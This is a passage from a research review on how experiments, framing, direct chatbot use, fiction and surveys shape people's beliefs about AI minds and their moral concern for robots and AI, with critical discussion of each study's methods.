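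Refusing an order is ambiguous too, because people sometimes refuse to hurt a victim they know is not real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) told participants to give shocks to a computer-generated learner in virtual reality, so they knew that nobody was getting hurt. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, a review, reports that six of the 23 people who saw and heard the learner throughout withdrew early, while all 11 who communicated with it mainly by text gave every shock. If the six would have withdrawn in either condition, chance would put them all in the larger group about one time in 13, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the victim affects whether people refuse.

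Milgram thought that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they attend only to the authority's demands and stop noticing the victim. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) note in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* that this view has many critics, though most of them rely on indirect or anecdotal evidence. The compassion that Bartneck and colleagues saw is also anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that people can still notice a robot's apparent distress while they obey.

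### The off switch and the hammer

Two years later, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, tried a similar experiment with much less pressure. Participants spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. An instruction sheet had told them they would have to switch iCat off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room and did not repeat it. iCat begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial. All 38 people whose sessions the researchers could analyse switched it off.

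Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to carry out the order if iCat had played well and spoken politely, and 11.8 seconds if it had played badly and been pushy. Bartneck and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as alive to some degree, but some participants may just have been waiting for a polite companion to finish its sentence. Each group had only 8 or 11 people. Because everyone received the same order, the differences reflect the robot's behaviour more than the experimenter's authority.

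Some people did refuse in a German experiment with 85 participants and a Nao robot. Of the 43 who heard Nao beg, 13 would not switch it off, according to Slashdot's *new study finds its harder to turn off a robot*. The request may have sounded less like an order, which would have made it easier for sympathetic people to refuse, but the robot and the tasks were also different from those in the iCat experiment. People had taken longer to switch off iCat when it was polite, whereas The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that people were more likely to spare Nao if it had been impersonal before it begged.

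In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) gave 25 design students a more violent order, to kill a small crawling robot with a hammer. Each student first spent three minutes guiding the robot with a flashlight. A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter handed the student the hammer and said to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes. All 25 students did at least some damage. Several objected, one calling it "inhumane", and almost all those whose videos the researchers could examine giggled or laughed towards the end, as some of Milgram's participants had.

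The students hit robots that were bad at following the light about three times as often as robots that were good at it. The difference may reflect greater respect for the cleverer robots, but Bartneck and Hu point out that a single hard blow could be a mercy killing and a series of light taps an attempt to limit the damage. Students may also have thought the better robot was more expensive. A camera fault lost most of the sound recordings, so the researchers could not use two more informative measures, how long people hesitated and how much urging they needed.

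In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) concede that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse. They instead asked people to judge abuse that someone else had committed. Participants watched 14 clips in which people mistreated either a man or a computer-generated robot that moved exactly as he did. The researchers analysed answers from 68 people who saw the robot and 59 who saw the man, and those who saw the robot did not find the abuse significantly more acceptable. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference. But if people who are under no orders disapprove of kicking a robot, those who hurt one when told to may disapprove as well.

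Giving people an alternative also makes their behaviour easier to interpret. Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University let participants choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Most participants readily shook the robot if it was silent, but chose the boring task if the robot made pitiful sounds, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Obedience can't explain why they chose the boring task. They may have pitied the robot or just disliked the noise.

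### A name and a life story

An authority can also influence people before they meet a machine, by how it introduces the machine. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to strike a small robotic toy with a mallet. They gave some toys a name and a backstory, and timed how long people hesitated. People who generally feel more concern for others tended to hesitate longer, and this link was stronger if the toy had a story. The story may therefore have mainly affected people already inclined to sympathise.

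Popular Science describes the participants as "less inclined" to hit a robot with a backstory, but someone who hesitates may still hit it. People might hesitate because the backstory makes them feel sorry for the toy. They might also think that somebody in the laboratory is fond of it, or find the request to smash it so odd that they wonder whether the researcher means it.

Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, tested a similar idea without violence. In their online experiment in Germany, 180 people solved a puzzle by copying moves that a robot demonstrated on video. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the rest saw Panda, an industrial arm. Within each group, half read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The other half read about its height, sensors and efficiency.

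On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 4, empathy averaged 2.06 among those who had read about Charlie and 1.86 among those who had read the technical description. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .071). If the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. The result doesn't show that the wording had no effect, because the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a tiny difference in the opposite direction to about 0.4 points more empathy among those who read about Charlie.

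Participants could also sign a petition for the robot to get a new sensor, write in its guestbook, or leave. Of the 90 people who had read about Charlie, 57 chose to do something for the robot, as did 54 of the 90 who had read the technical description. But many in the second group explained that a new sensor would make the robot more efficient, so signing the petition was a poor measure of empathy.

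A larger problem is that the life story did not have its intended effect. Participants who had read about Charlie did not rate the robot's capabilities as significantly more human-like than the others did (p = .389). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people accept a human-like description. Several participants did write that they wanted Charlie to have more fun with his friends, but they may have been playing along with the story.

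Earlier experiments that Schömbs and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they had read a human-like description of it, regardless of how the robot looked. In another, people gave more money to repair a robot after reading a technical description, perhaps because it made the purpose of the repair clearer. In a third, researchers introduced a robot to children as either a friend or a thing, but the label had no clear effect on how the children treated it. Several children explained that adults were allowed to put the robot away, so the presence of an adult may have mattered more than the label.

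By contrast, Pauketat and colleagues found that calling an AI sentient raised both mind attribution and moral consideration. They told participants outright that the AI had feelings, whereas readers had to infer Charlie's feelings from a story about board games. But participants who then said the AI could feel may only have been repeating the description. The change in moral consideration is more informative, because the description included nothing about how anyone should treat AI.

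In the experiment by Schömbs and colleagues, empathy for the robot depended more on the person than on how the robot was described. Scores on a questionnaire about how readily people see human qualities in technology accounted for nearly 10% of the variation in empathy, compared with about 2% for the description. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who give high ratings on one questionnaire may also do so on another. Still, the result would explain why people react differently to the same introduction.

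### Correcting beliefs about legal rights

Most adults presumably realise that life stories like Charlie's are invented, so true information might be more persuasive. For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 US users of Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether future robots or AI programs should have each of 11 rights. They converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, participants opposed every right except protection against cruel treatment (0.17). They most strongly opposed the right to own assets (−0.98) and the right to life (−0.96).

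Each participant then read one of four sets of information cards, chosen at random, and answered questions about the same 11 rights again. Reading the cards took about a minute and a half on average. Support rose in all four groups:

| What the cards explained | Participants | Rise in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-humans such as corporations and a river in New Zealand already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
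| The law does not require a holder of rights to be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what an entity needs in order to have legal rights | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

These changes are small to moderate. Support rose for every right, but no right went from average opposition to average support. Of the participants who had opposed rights overall, about 17% favoured them after reading the cards. Lima and colleagues also surveyed 164 people chosen to represent the US population, who ranked the rights in a similar order. The surveys differed, so the researchers did not compare the strength of support between the two samples, and the second sample does not confirm the sizes of the changes.

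The cards were about law and did not mention whether AI can feel. A corporation can sue and own property, though nobody thinks it suffers. Someone who learns that corporations have these rights may reasonably become more open to letting a robot be sued without feeling any more concern for it. The cards about non-humans, which mentioned corporations' rights to sue and make contracts, had their largest effects on those rights.

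The question about cruelty is the closest to moral concern, and the cards barely changed the average answer (0.17 before, 0.21 after). That average was close to the middle of a scale that went up to 2, so Lima and colleagues are unconvincing when they suggest that answers were already positive and had little room to rise. A simpler explanation is that facts about corporations and rivers are irrelevant to whether it is wrong to be cruel to a robot. Support for a right to life did rise, from −0.96 to −0.67, so the cards may have had some influence beyond purely legal matters.

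The wording of the question also mattered. Before reading any cards, participants who saw a statement that robots should have "the right" to protection from cruel treatment supported it less than those who saw the same statement without that word. The difference was at least 0.39 standard deviations, nearly as large as the overall effect of the most persuasive cards. Many people apparently oppose cruelty to robots but do not want to call protection from it a right.

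### Guessing what the researcher wants

All these experiments have a problem that psychologists call *demand characteristics*, the clues from which participants can guess what a study is about and how they are supposed to respond. The psychiatrist Martin Orne described it in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He had tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave participants huge stacks of sums and told them to tear up each sheet when they finished it, and they kept going for hours. Most assumed that the task had some purpose. A student who was given a hammer and told a strange story about robot genes could easily assume the same about that experiment.

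Bartneck and Keijsers point out that trying to make a good impression could also make participants gentler or harsher. A person might treat a robot kindly to seem decent, or rudely to seem rational. An experimenter who introduces a robot as Charlie hints to participants which impression would be welcome.

Lima and colleagues accept that answering similar questions twice could have encouraged people to change their answers. They think this had little influence, partly because participants spent enough time reading the cards and because support rose consistently. But support would probably also have risen consistently if participants had guessed the aim, since all the cards leaned towards extending rights. Nobody answered the questions twice without reading any cards, so the size of the effect of answering twice is unknown.

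The four sets of cards provide a partial check. Support rose by 0.41 points after the cards about non-humans and by 0.13 after those about women, slaves and children. Both groups answered twice, so repetition alone does not explain the difference of 0.28 points. Some of it is probably persuasion, although the cards about rivers and corporations may also have made the researchers' aim more obvious.

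Research on other topics suggests that participants' guesses about a study's aim usually have modest effects on their answers. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told participants which way the researchers expected them to respond. From the resulting changes in 11 standard tasks, they estimated that trying to meet researchers' expectations could typically account for about 0.13 standard deviations. That is roughly the size of the two smallest effects in the rights experiment and less than a third of the largest. The comparison is rough because people may be more eager to please when answering an unfamiliar question about robots than one about money.

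### Telling people what experts think

The cards about disagreement among scholars come closest to telling people what experts think, but they described disagreement about law. To find out whether experts influence beliefs about AI minds, a researcher could randomly assign participants to read either what consciousness scientists believe about a particular chatbot or an equally long text about something else. A third group could read the same opinion from the company that makes the chatbot. If participants were weighing the evidence, they should allow for both the company's commercial interests and its knowledge of its own product.

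The average answer could hide the effect of an expert estimate, because the estimate should pull people in different directions. Suppose half the participants think there is a 5% chance that a chatbot can feel and the other half think there is a 35% chance. They then read that experts put it at 20%, and each person moves halfway towards that figure. The first group rises to 12.5% and the second falls to 27.5%. Everyone has changed their answer by 7.5 points, but the average is still 20%. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants for their own estimates beforehand, or at least look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

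Even if participants' answers moved clearly towards 20%, they might only have remembered the number and thought they were supposed to use it. Asking them how wrong it would be to insult or delete the chatbot would help, because the expert estimate gives them no answer to copy. However, that question would also test whether belief leads to moral concern.

Measuring attitudes again after a delay would be a better safeguard. Bartneck, Schömbs, Lima and their colleagues measured people's reactions during or immediately after a single session, so their studies cannot show whether any change lasted a week. A researcher could contact the same people a month later with a seemingly unrelated technology survey that includes a few questions about AI. By then most participants would have little reason to please the original researcher, and many would have forgotten the exact figure. If those who had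 read the experts' opinion still answered differently from those who had not, the opinion had probably changed their beliefs.

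## What direct use, perspective taking and fiction do

Attitudes toward machines may depend mainly on the machines themselves. If a chatbot seems conscious to nearly everyone who talks to it, the influence of parents or experts isn't needed to explain why its users think it can feel. Researchers have tested this possibility by comparing machines with different features and by having people talk to a chatbot for weeks. They have also tried to change attitudes without a machine present, by asking people to imagine a machine's point of view or by showing them videos and stories.

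### Which features people respond to

It is hard to tell which feature of a real machine people are responding to. A humanoid robot usually has a face, talks and shows emotions, so if people object to harming it, any of these could be the reason. A conjoint experiment separates their effects by combining features at random in descriptions of imaginary machines.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, gave each of 1,163 US adults 13 pairs of such descriptions and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description covered seven of 11 features, such as what kind of body the being had and how well it recognised emotions. The researchers assigned the features at random, so beings with human-like bodies were on average no cleverer or more emotional than beings without bodies. If participants chose them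 more often, the cause was therefore the body or random error.

The effect of a feature is how much more often participants chose beings that had it, averaged over the other features. Beings that acted on moral judgments "to a great extent" had an advantage of 23.7 percentage points over beings that did not do so at all. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so the average is 50%, and the advantage works out at about 62% against 38%. These are the effects of all 11 features:

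| Feature | Comparison | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | To a great extent, or not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | To a great extent, or not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | To a great extent, or not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent, or not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | Human-like, or none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | To a great extent, or not at all | 12.2 |
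| Uses human language | To a great extent, or not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | To a great extent, or not at all | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | To a great extent, or not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | To a great extent, or somewhat | 8.4 |
| Purpose | Companionship, or another purpose | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Avoiding damage is the feature that most suggests pain, but it counted only about half as much as moral judgment. Ladak and colleagues think that people see AI as a threat, and so give moral consideration mainly to machines that seem friendly towards them. Another possibility is that a machine with moral judgment sounds more human. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked beings whose features made them seem more human. Researchers could test these explanations by describing machines with human-like but hostile motives,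 which should still have an advantage if people mainly value human-likeness.

The experiment ranks machines but does not measure how much concern people have for any of them. Even a participant who thought it was fine to smash every robot had to choose one from each pair. Participants also read about the machines without meeting any, so the results show which beliefs about a machine affect moral judgments, but not where people get those beliefs. A person could learn that a chatbot recognises emotions by talking to it, seeing an advertisement or hearing about it from a friend.

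*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) examines 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Three researchers scored each passage for eight features, and 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in it. Claude tended to seem more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious in passages that displayed a lot of knowledge, perhaps because these read like an encyclopedia.

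Kang and colleagues didn't vary the features independently, so a passage of self-reflection might have seemed conscious partly because it was about consciousness. Participants also disagreed a good deal, which can't be seen in the averages. When the researchers analysed each participant separately, the eight features reliably predicted the ratings of only 82 of the 123. Self-reflection had a clear effect on 39 people's ratings, and expressed emotion on 35. The researchers sorted the 82 into seven groups, which responded to different features. Fluent language made Claude seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another.

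Everyone had read the same 99 passages, so this disagreement must have come from the readers. Machines' features can explain why one machine seems more conscious than another, but not why two people disagree about identical behaviour.

Even believing that a machine can feel seems to have a limited effect on moral concern. In one experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, 256 US adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion felt "intense pleasure" when a breeze cooled the room, and the others read that it felt nothing. Reading that Corion felt pleasure raised ratings of its mind by 2.14 standard deviations, but raised two measures of moral consideration for AI in general by only 0.26 and 0.24. The 0.24 increase was not statistically significant.

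Every group's description said whether Corion had feelings, so those differences also include the effect of denying that it did. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, describing Corion as either autonomous or sentient raised moral consideration, but describing it as both did not reliably raise moral consideration further.

### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

In the study by Kang and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often also thought AI consciousness more likely, but they may have used chatbots more because they already believed this. Surveys of existing users have the same problem. The 82 Replika users surveyed in *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) had all chosen to use a companion chatbot. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning chatbot use at random.

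*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a steering vector, a pattern of changes to the numbers the model computes as it produces a reply, that made the model more "relationship-seeking". They made five versions of the model by varying how much of the vector they added or subtracted, much as a drug trial varies the dose. When they added the vector, the model joked, disclosed things about itself, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived through experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

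After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 11.0 percentage points higher on whether AI seems conscious than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding versions. They also scored 4.9 points higher on whether AI really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain. Most participants still believed that AI isn't conscious and can't feel these things. The smaller effect on belief makes sense, since people can find a film character lifelike without thinking the character exists.

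People were randomly assigned to the versions, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change beliefs about AI minds, though it is not clear how. The warm versions claimed to have had experiences, and some users may have believed them as they would a friend. Others may have reacted to the warm tone. Testing a version that was equally warm but regularly said it had no feelings would help separate these effects. The trial also compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so the gap could partly reflect the cold versions making AI seem less conscious than people had thought.

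Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to the model just once. In this group, the relationship-seeking versions raised belief in AI consciousness by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that beliefs about AI in general change only after repeated conversations. They may be right, but they did not assign people at random between the two studies. The single-conversation group also completed the final survey about a month after talking to the model, whereas the others had been talking to it throughout, so one conversation might have had an effect that wore off. Surveying some participants on the day of their conversation would show whether it did.

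Weeks of use also test Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. But they also saw these versions as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14.5 points, and that difference was stable after the first week. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking versions.

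Someone can be sad to lose a chatbot without feeling moral concern for it or thinking that it has lost anything. Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Some participants may have felt they owed the model a farewell, while others may only have wanted to mark the end of a month's routine.

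Chatbots in general also seem to be getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. If a survey found that belief in AI consciousness rose over those years, the cause could therefore be people's shared exposure to warmer chatbots rather than their influence on one another.

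In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The researchers first measured anthropomorphism on day 7, so the trial cannot show how much participants' views of Replika had changed since the start.

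The Replika study does provide evidence about which people saw the chatbot as more human-like. Participants began by rating statements such as "I want or need company right now". Among the 78 people who finished the Replika condition, those who agreed more strongly tended to anthropomorphise it more (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start was almost uncorrelated with anthropomorphism (0.03). Epley and colleagues' 2008 study had linked the two, but the newer result suggests that wanting company matters more than being lonely. Guingrich and Graziano point out that chronically lonely people may distrust others and withdraw from them.

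Participants' existing views of AI also predicted how human-like they later found Replika. One model explained 75% of the variation, but it used 20 predictors for 78 people, so it probably fitted a good deal of noise. A more cautious model explained 35%, and most of the predictors it kept were existing views of AI. Participants could have picked up those views from friends, films or the news years earlier. Even when people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot, earlier social influence may affect how they see it.

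### Imagining a machine's point of view

Few people will spend a month with a machine just to improve their attitude toward it. Asking them to imagine how it feels would take much less time and effort. Psychologists call this perspective taking, and Steven Pinker has suggested that it helped widen the range of beings people care about. Experiments have found that it can improve attitudes toward other groups, including other races and the elderly.

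Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, tried it on a farmed pig and an artificial worker. In one experiment, 271 US adults read about a pig's life in a crowded shed and its slaughter. In the other, 273 read about an "emulation", a hypothetical software copy of a human brain. It worked in an unpleasant factory until the owners shut it down as obsolete. About a third of the participants in each experiment had instructions to imagine the character's feelings, another third had instructions to stay objective, and the rest had no instructions. They then answered on scales from 1 to 7:

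| Average rating | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Sympathy for the emulation | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

People who imagined the character's feelings reported more sympathy than those who tried to stay objective. But moral concern did not differ reliably between the groups in either experiment, and average concern for emulations was almost identical.

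Ladak and colleagues explain this by suggesting that objectivity had benefits of its own, which cancelled out the effect of sympathy. In standardised units, they estimated that staying objective rather than imagining the emulation's feelings lowered moral concern by 0.07 through reduced sympathy, and by 0.05 because participants felt less close to the emulation. It also raised concern by 0.14 in some way they had not measured. The total is

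−0.07 − 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.02

or practically nothing. They speculate that people who stayed objective had reasoned more carefully, and had concluded that it doesn't matter morally whether a mind runs on a brain or on software.

The calculation is weak evidence for this hypothesis because the researchers did not control how much sympathy each person felt. Some participants may have reported more sympathy because they already cared about artificial beings, and the calculation would then exaggerate how much sympathy increases concern. Because the three parts have to add up to a total near zero, it would also exaggerate the supposed benefit of objectivity. A simpler explanation is that the instructions had little effect on moral concern.

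The instructions to imagine the character's feelings may have made little difference because all the participants had read a distressing story, so even those without instructions had thought a good deal about those feelings. Their focus on the emulation's feelings averaged 3.40 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.80 for people told to imagine them. Participants also found the emulation story hard to believe, rating it 2.51 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.32 for the pig story. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may find it too difficult to take the perspective of such a remote being. They might find this easier with a chatbot they use every day, although they might also feel sillier doing it.

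Imagining how to treat a machine may do more to make people see a mind in it than imagining its feelings. In *We Perceive a Mind in a Robot When We Help It* (2017), Tetsushi Tanibe and colleagues asked people to imagine scenes in which someone treated a robot kindly. Participants attributed more of a mind to the robot, but only if they took the kind person's point of view. This gives some support to the idea that a norm of treating machines gently could eventually lead people to see minds in them.

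### Videos and fiction

Far more people have seen robots on a screen than in person. In *"I Saw It on YouTube!"* (2021), Dennis Küster and colleagues studied how online videos affect what people think about robots' minds and moral standing. According to the review in Ladak and colleagues' conjoint study, people thought it worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one, and gave visibly damaged robots more moral consideration than undamaged ones. A clip of someone kicking a robot might therefore increase viewers' concern for the robot, even if the person who made the clip found the kicking funny.

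The person who makes an online video of a robot usually chooses what to film and adds a title and perhaps sad music, and other viewers leave comments. People who feel sorry for the robot may be reacting to any of these. To isolate the influence of other viewers, researchers could show everyone the same clip and vary only the comments. They could then compare the reactions of people who saw sympathetic comments with those of people who saw jokes.

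Fiction can give a machine a life and motives. In *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet a human-like robot. Some first read a science-fiction story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot, and the rest read nothing. The story readers found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. But a person can be at ease with a robot and still think it has no moral standing, so this is at most indirect evidence about moral concern.

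Research on attitudes toward animals gives a better idea of what fiction might do to moral concern. In *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare* (2016), Wojciech Małecki and colleagues had more than 1,800 people read an extract from a novel. People whose extract described the physical abuse of an animal then showed more concern for animal welfare than those who read an unrelated extract. Most readers already believe that animals feel pain, so the story only had to make that pain vivid. A story about a suffering robot would also have to persuade readers that a real robot could suffer, or make them care despite their doubts.

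People's values can also affect which stories they choose and, in games, the decisions they make. Someone who already sympathises with androids may be more likely to watch a film about an android's struggle for freedom, so a correlation between attitudes and viewing habits would not show that films change attitudes. In the video game Detroit: Become Human, players make choices for androids in a society that mistreats them. *"I Don't Want To Shoot The Android"*, a 2022 study by Karina Arrambide and colleagues, found that players' real-life moral intuitions carried over into their decisions in the game.

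News coverage may also change how people react to the same description of an AI. In one of the experiments with Corion, describing it as sentient increased support for bans on advanced AI. In a later experiment the same description reduced that support, and in another it had no effect. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the release of ChatGPT between the first two of these, or the labels used in the experiments, may have changed people's reactions. The effects were small enough that chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

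### When attitudes spread to other beings

So far the evidence has mostly concerned attitudes toward the machine that people used or read about. Moral spillover is the transfer of such attitudes from one being to another. For example, a person who becomes fond of one chatbot may start to care about chatbots in general. Spillover matters for public attitudes because many people form a view of AI from the one or two machines they know.

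When one AI behaves badly, people can think worse of other AIs too. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis had 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that acted immorally. Participants then thought that both this assistant and other assistants of the same kind deserved less moral concern. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and called it simply an AI or a human. Attitudes still spread from one AI to AIs in general, but no longer from one human to humans in general.

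The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. This is sometimes reasonable, because thousands of chatbots may run on the same model and share its faults. But people who treat "AI" as a single thing will also blame one company's product for another's behaviour. The result fits the conjoint experiment, in which people gave more consideration to cooperative machines with moral judgment. If concern depends on good behaviour, one well-publicised case of harm could lower it for machines that weren't involved.

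The perspective-taking experiments also tested for spillover by including questions about all animals or all artificial beings, as well as about pigs and emulations. More sympathy for the emulation was associated with less prejudice against artificial beings in general. However, each participant answered both sets of questions and may have adjusted one answer to be consistent with the other. Ladak and colleagues recommend asking different people about each group.

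Attitudes toward machines can also affect attitudes toward people, with less predictable results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Kim and McGill (2023) in which people watched a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance, which gave them reason to see it as more human, were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers. Watching a machine do what people do may make people seem more like machines. Seeing robots as more human therefore doesn't guarantee kinder behaviour toward people.

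In their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who anthropomorphised Replika more reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better. But anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on a separate questionnaire about social health, and the Replika group did no better or worse than the group that played word games. People who are enthusiastic about a chatbot may overstate its benefits, so a more convincing test would ask their family and friends whether the relationships had changed.

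### Comparing machines with other people

Few of these results allow a fair comparison with the effects of social influence, because the researchers measured different outcomes. For example, Kirk and colleagues asked whether AI is conscious, Lima and colleagues asked about legal rights, and Zhou and colleagues measured empathy for humans.

The two most comparable studies are laboratory experiments in which a confederate mistreated a Cozmo robot. The victim's reaction affected participants' distress in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but the bystander robots' reactions did not affect reported empathy in Connolly and colleagues'. Taken at face value, this suggests that the victim's behaviour affects people's feelings more than the bystanders' behaviour does. However, distress and empathy are not quite the same, and both experiments were small. The bystanders were also robots, and a friend's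 sadness might have a much larger effect than a robot's.

A conjoint experiment could measure the influence of a machine's features and of other people's opinions on the same scale. Researchers would randomly vary the machine's described body and behaviour, along with the stated percentage of its users who think it is wrong to harm it. If participants chose machines with 90% support 12 percentage points more often than those with 10% support, other people's opinions would matter about as much as whether the machine tries to avoid damage. Participants would still be judging imaginary machines, and might pay more attention to a printed percentage than to people's opinions in everyday life.

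Researchers could test the same question with a real chatbot by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold version and, independently, to a discussion group whose other members say either that the chatbot has feelings or that it has none. Everyone would later answer the same questions in private about the chatbot's mind and moral standing. The experiment would show whether the chatbot's manner or the group's opinion had the larger effect, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a group that insists the chatbot has feelings might persuade only people whose own chatbot talks as if it does.

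## Surveys of the public and of researchers

Surveys can show how many people in a country hold a particular belief about artificial minds, and whether that number is growing, if they use a representative sample and repeat the same questions. Experiments can't show either, though they can show that a warm chatbot changes some people's beliefs. Surveys are much less useful for explaining why anyone's attitude changed.

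### The AIMS survey from 2021 to 2024

Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has put nearly identical questions to a new sample of US adults in each wave. Participants read that a sentient AI is one that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, which surveyed 1,232 adults at the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

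Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% agreed that they belong in the moral circle. Most participants did not think such AIs existed. Only about a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs was one of the most important social issues, and few were willing to join a demonstration on their behalf, though the researchers had expected less sympathy.

The second wave, in April and May 2023, surveyed 1,169 adults. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in a report with the same title, compared 93 measures with those from 2021. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce about five "significant" changes by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for this, and nine changes survived. Here are some of the results:

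| Measure | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs may be harmful to me personally | 51% agreed | 59% agreed |
| AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 65% agreed | 70% agreed |
| AIs may be harmful to future generations | 69% agreed | 75% agreed |
| Current AIs can think analytically (0 to 100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Current AIs have feelings (0 to 100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% agreed | 71% agreed |

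People had become more afraid of AI and more impressed by its thinking. They also credited it with slightly more feeling, though the average rating was still well below the middle of the scale. Support for treating sentient AIs with respect fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether moral concern rose. The 2023 report found a reliable increase for only one of 11 kinds of machine, animal-like companion robots. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) cites a later analysis of the same two waves that used different statistical tests. It found significant increases in both mind perception and moral concern, with more concern for nearly all of the 11 kinds. Neither analysis found a reliable change in agreement with general statements about how people should treat sentient AIs, so participants may have become more concerned about particular machines without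 changing their general principles.

In the latest published wave, from November and December 2024, 66% of the 1,099 adults surveyed supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Sampling error could account for a difference of about 4 or 5 points between waves, so the rise from 2021 to 2023 might be chance, but the whole rise since 2021 probably isn't. However, Sentience Institute also reports 69% for 2023, probably from a supplementary survey it ran that year. If two surveys in one year can differ by seven points, a rise of eight points over three years is weaker evidence that opinion changed.

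Support for a ban is also weak evidence of moral concern, since people may want one either to prevent machines from suffering or to protect themselves from machines. In 2021, people who felt more threatened by AI were more cautious about developing sentient AI, but caution was unrelated to how much moral consideration they gave it. Fear is therefore the more likely reason for the rise in support, especially since perceived threat had also increased by 2023.

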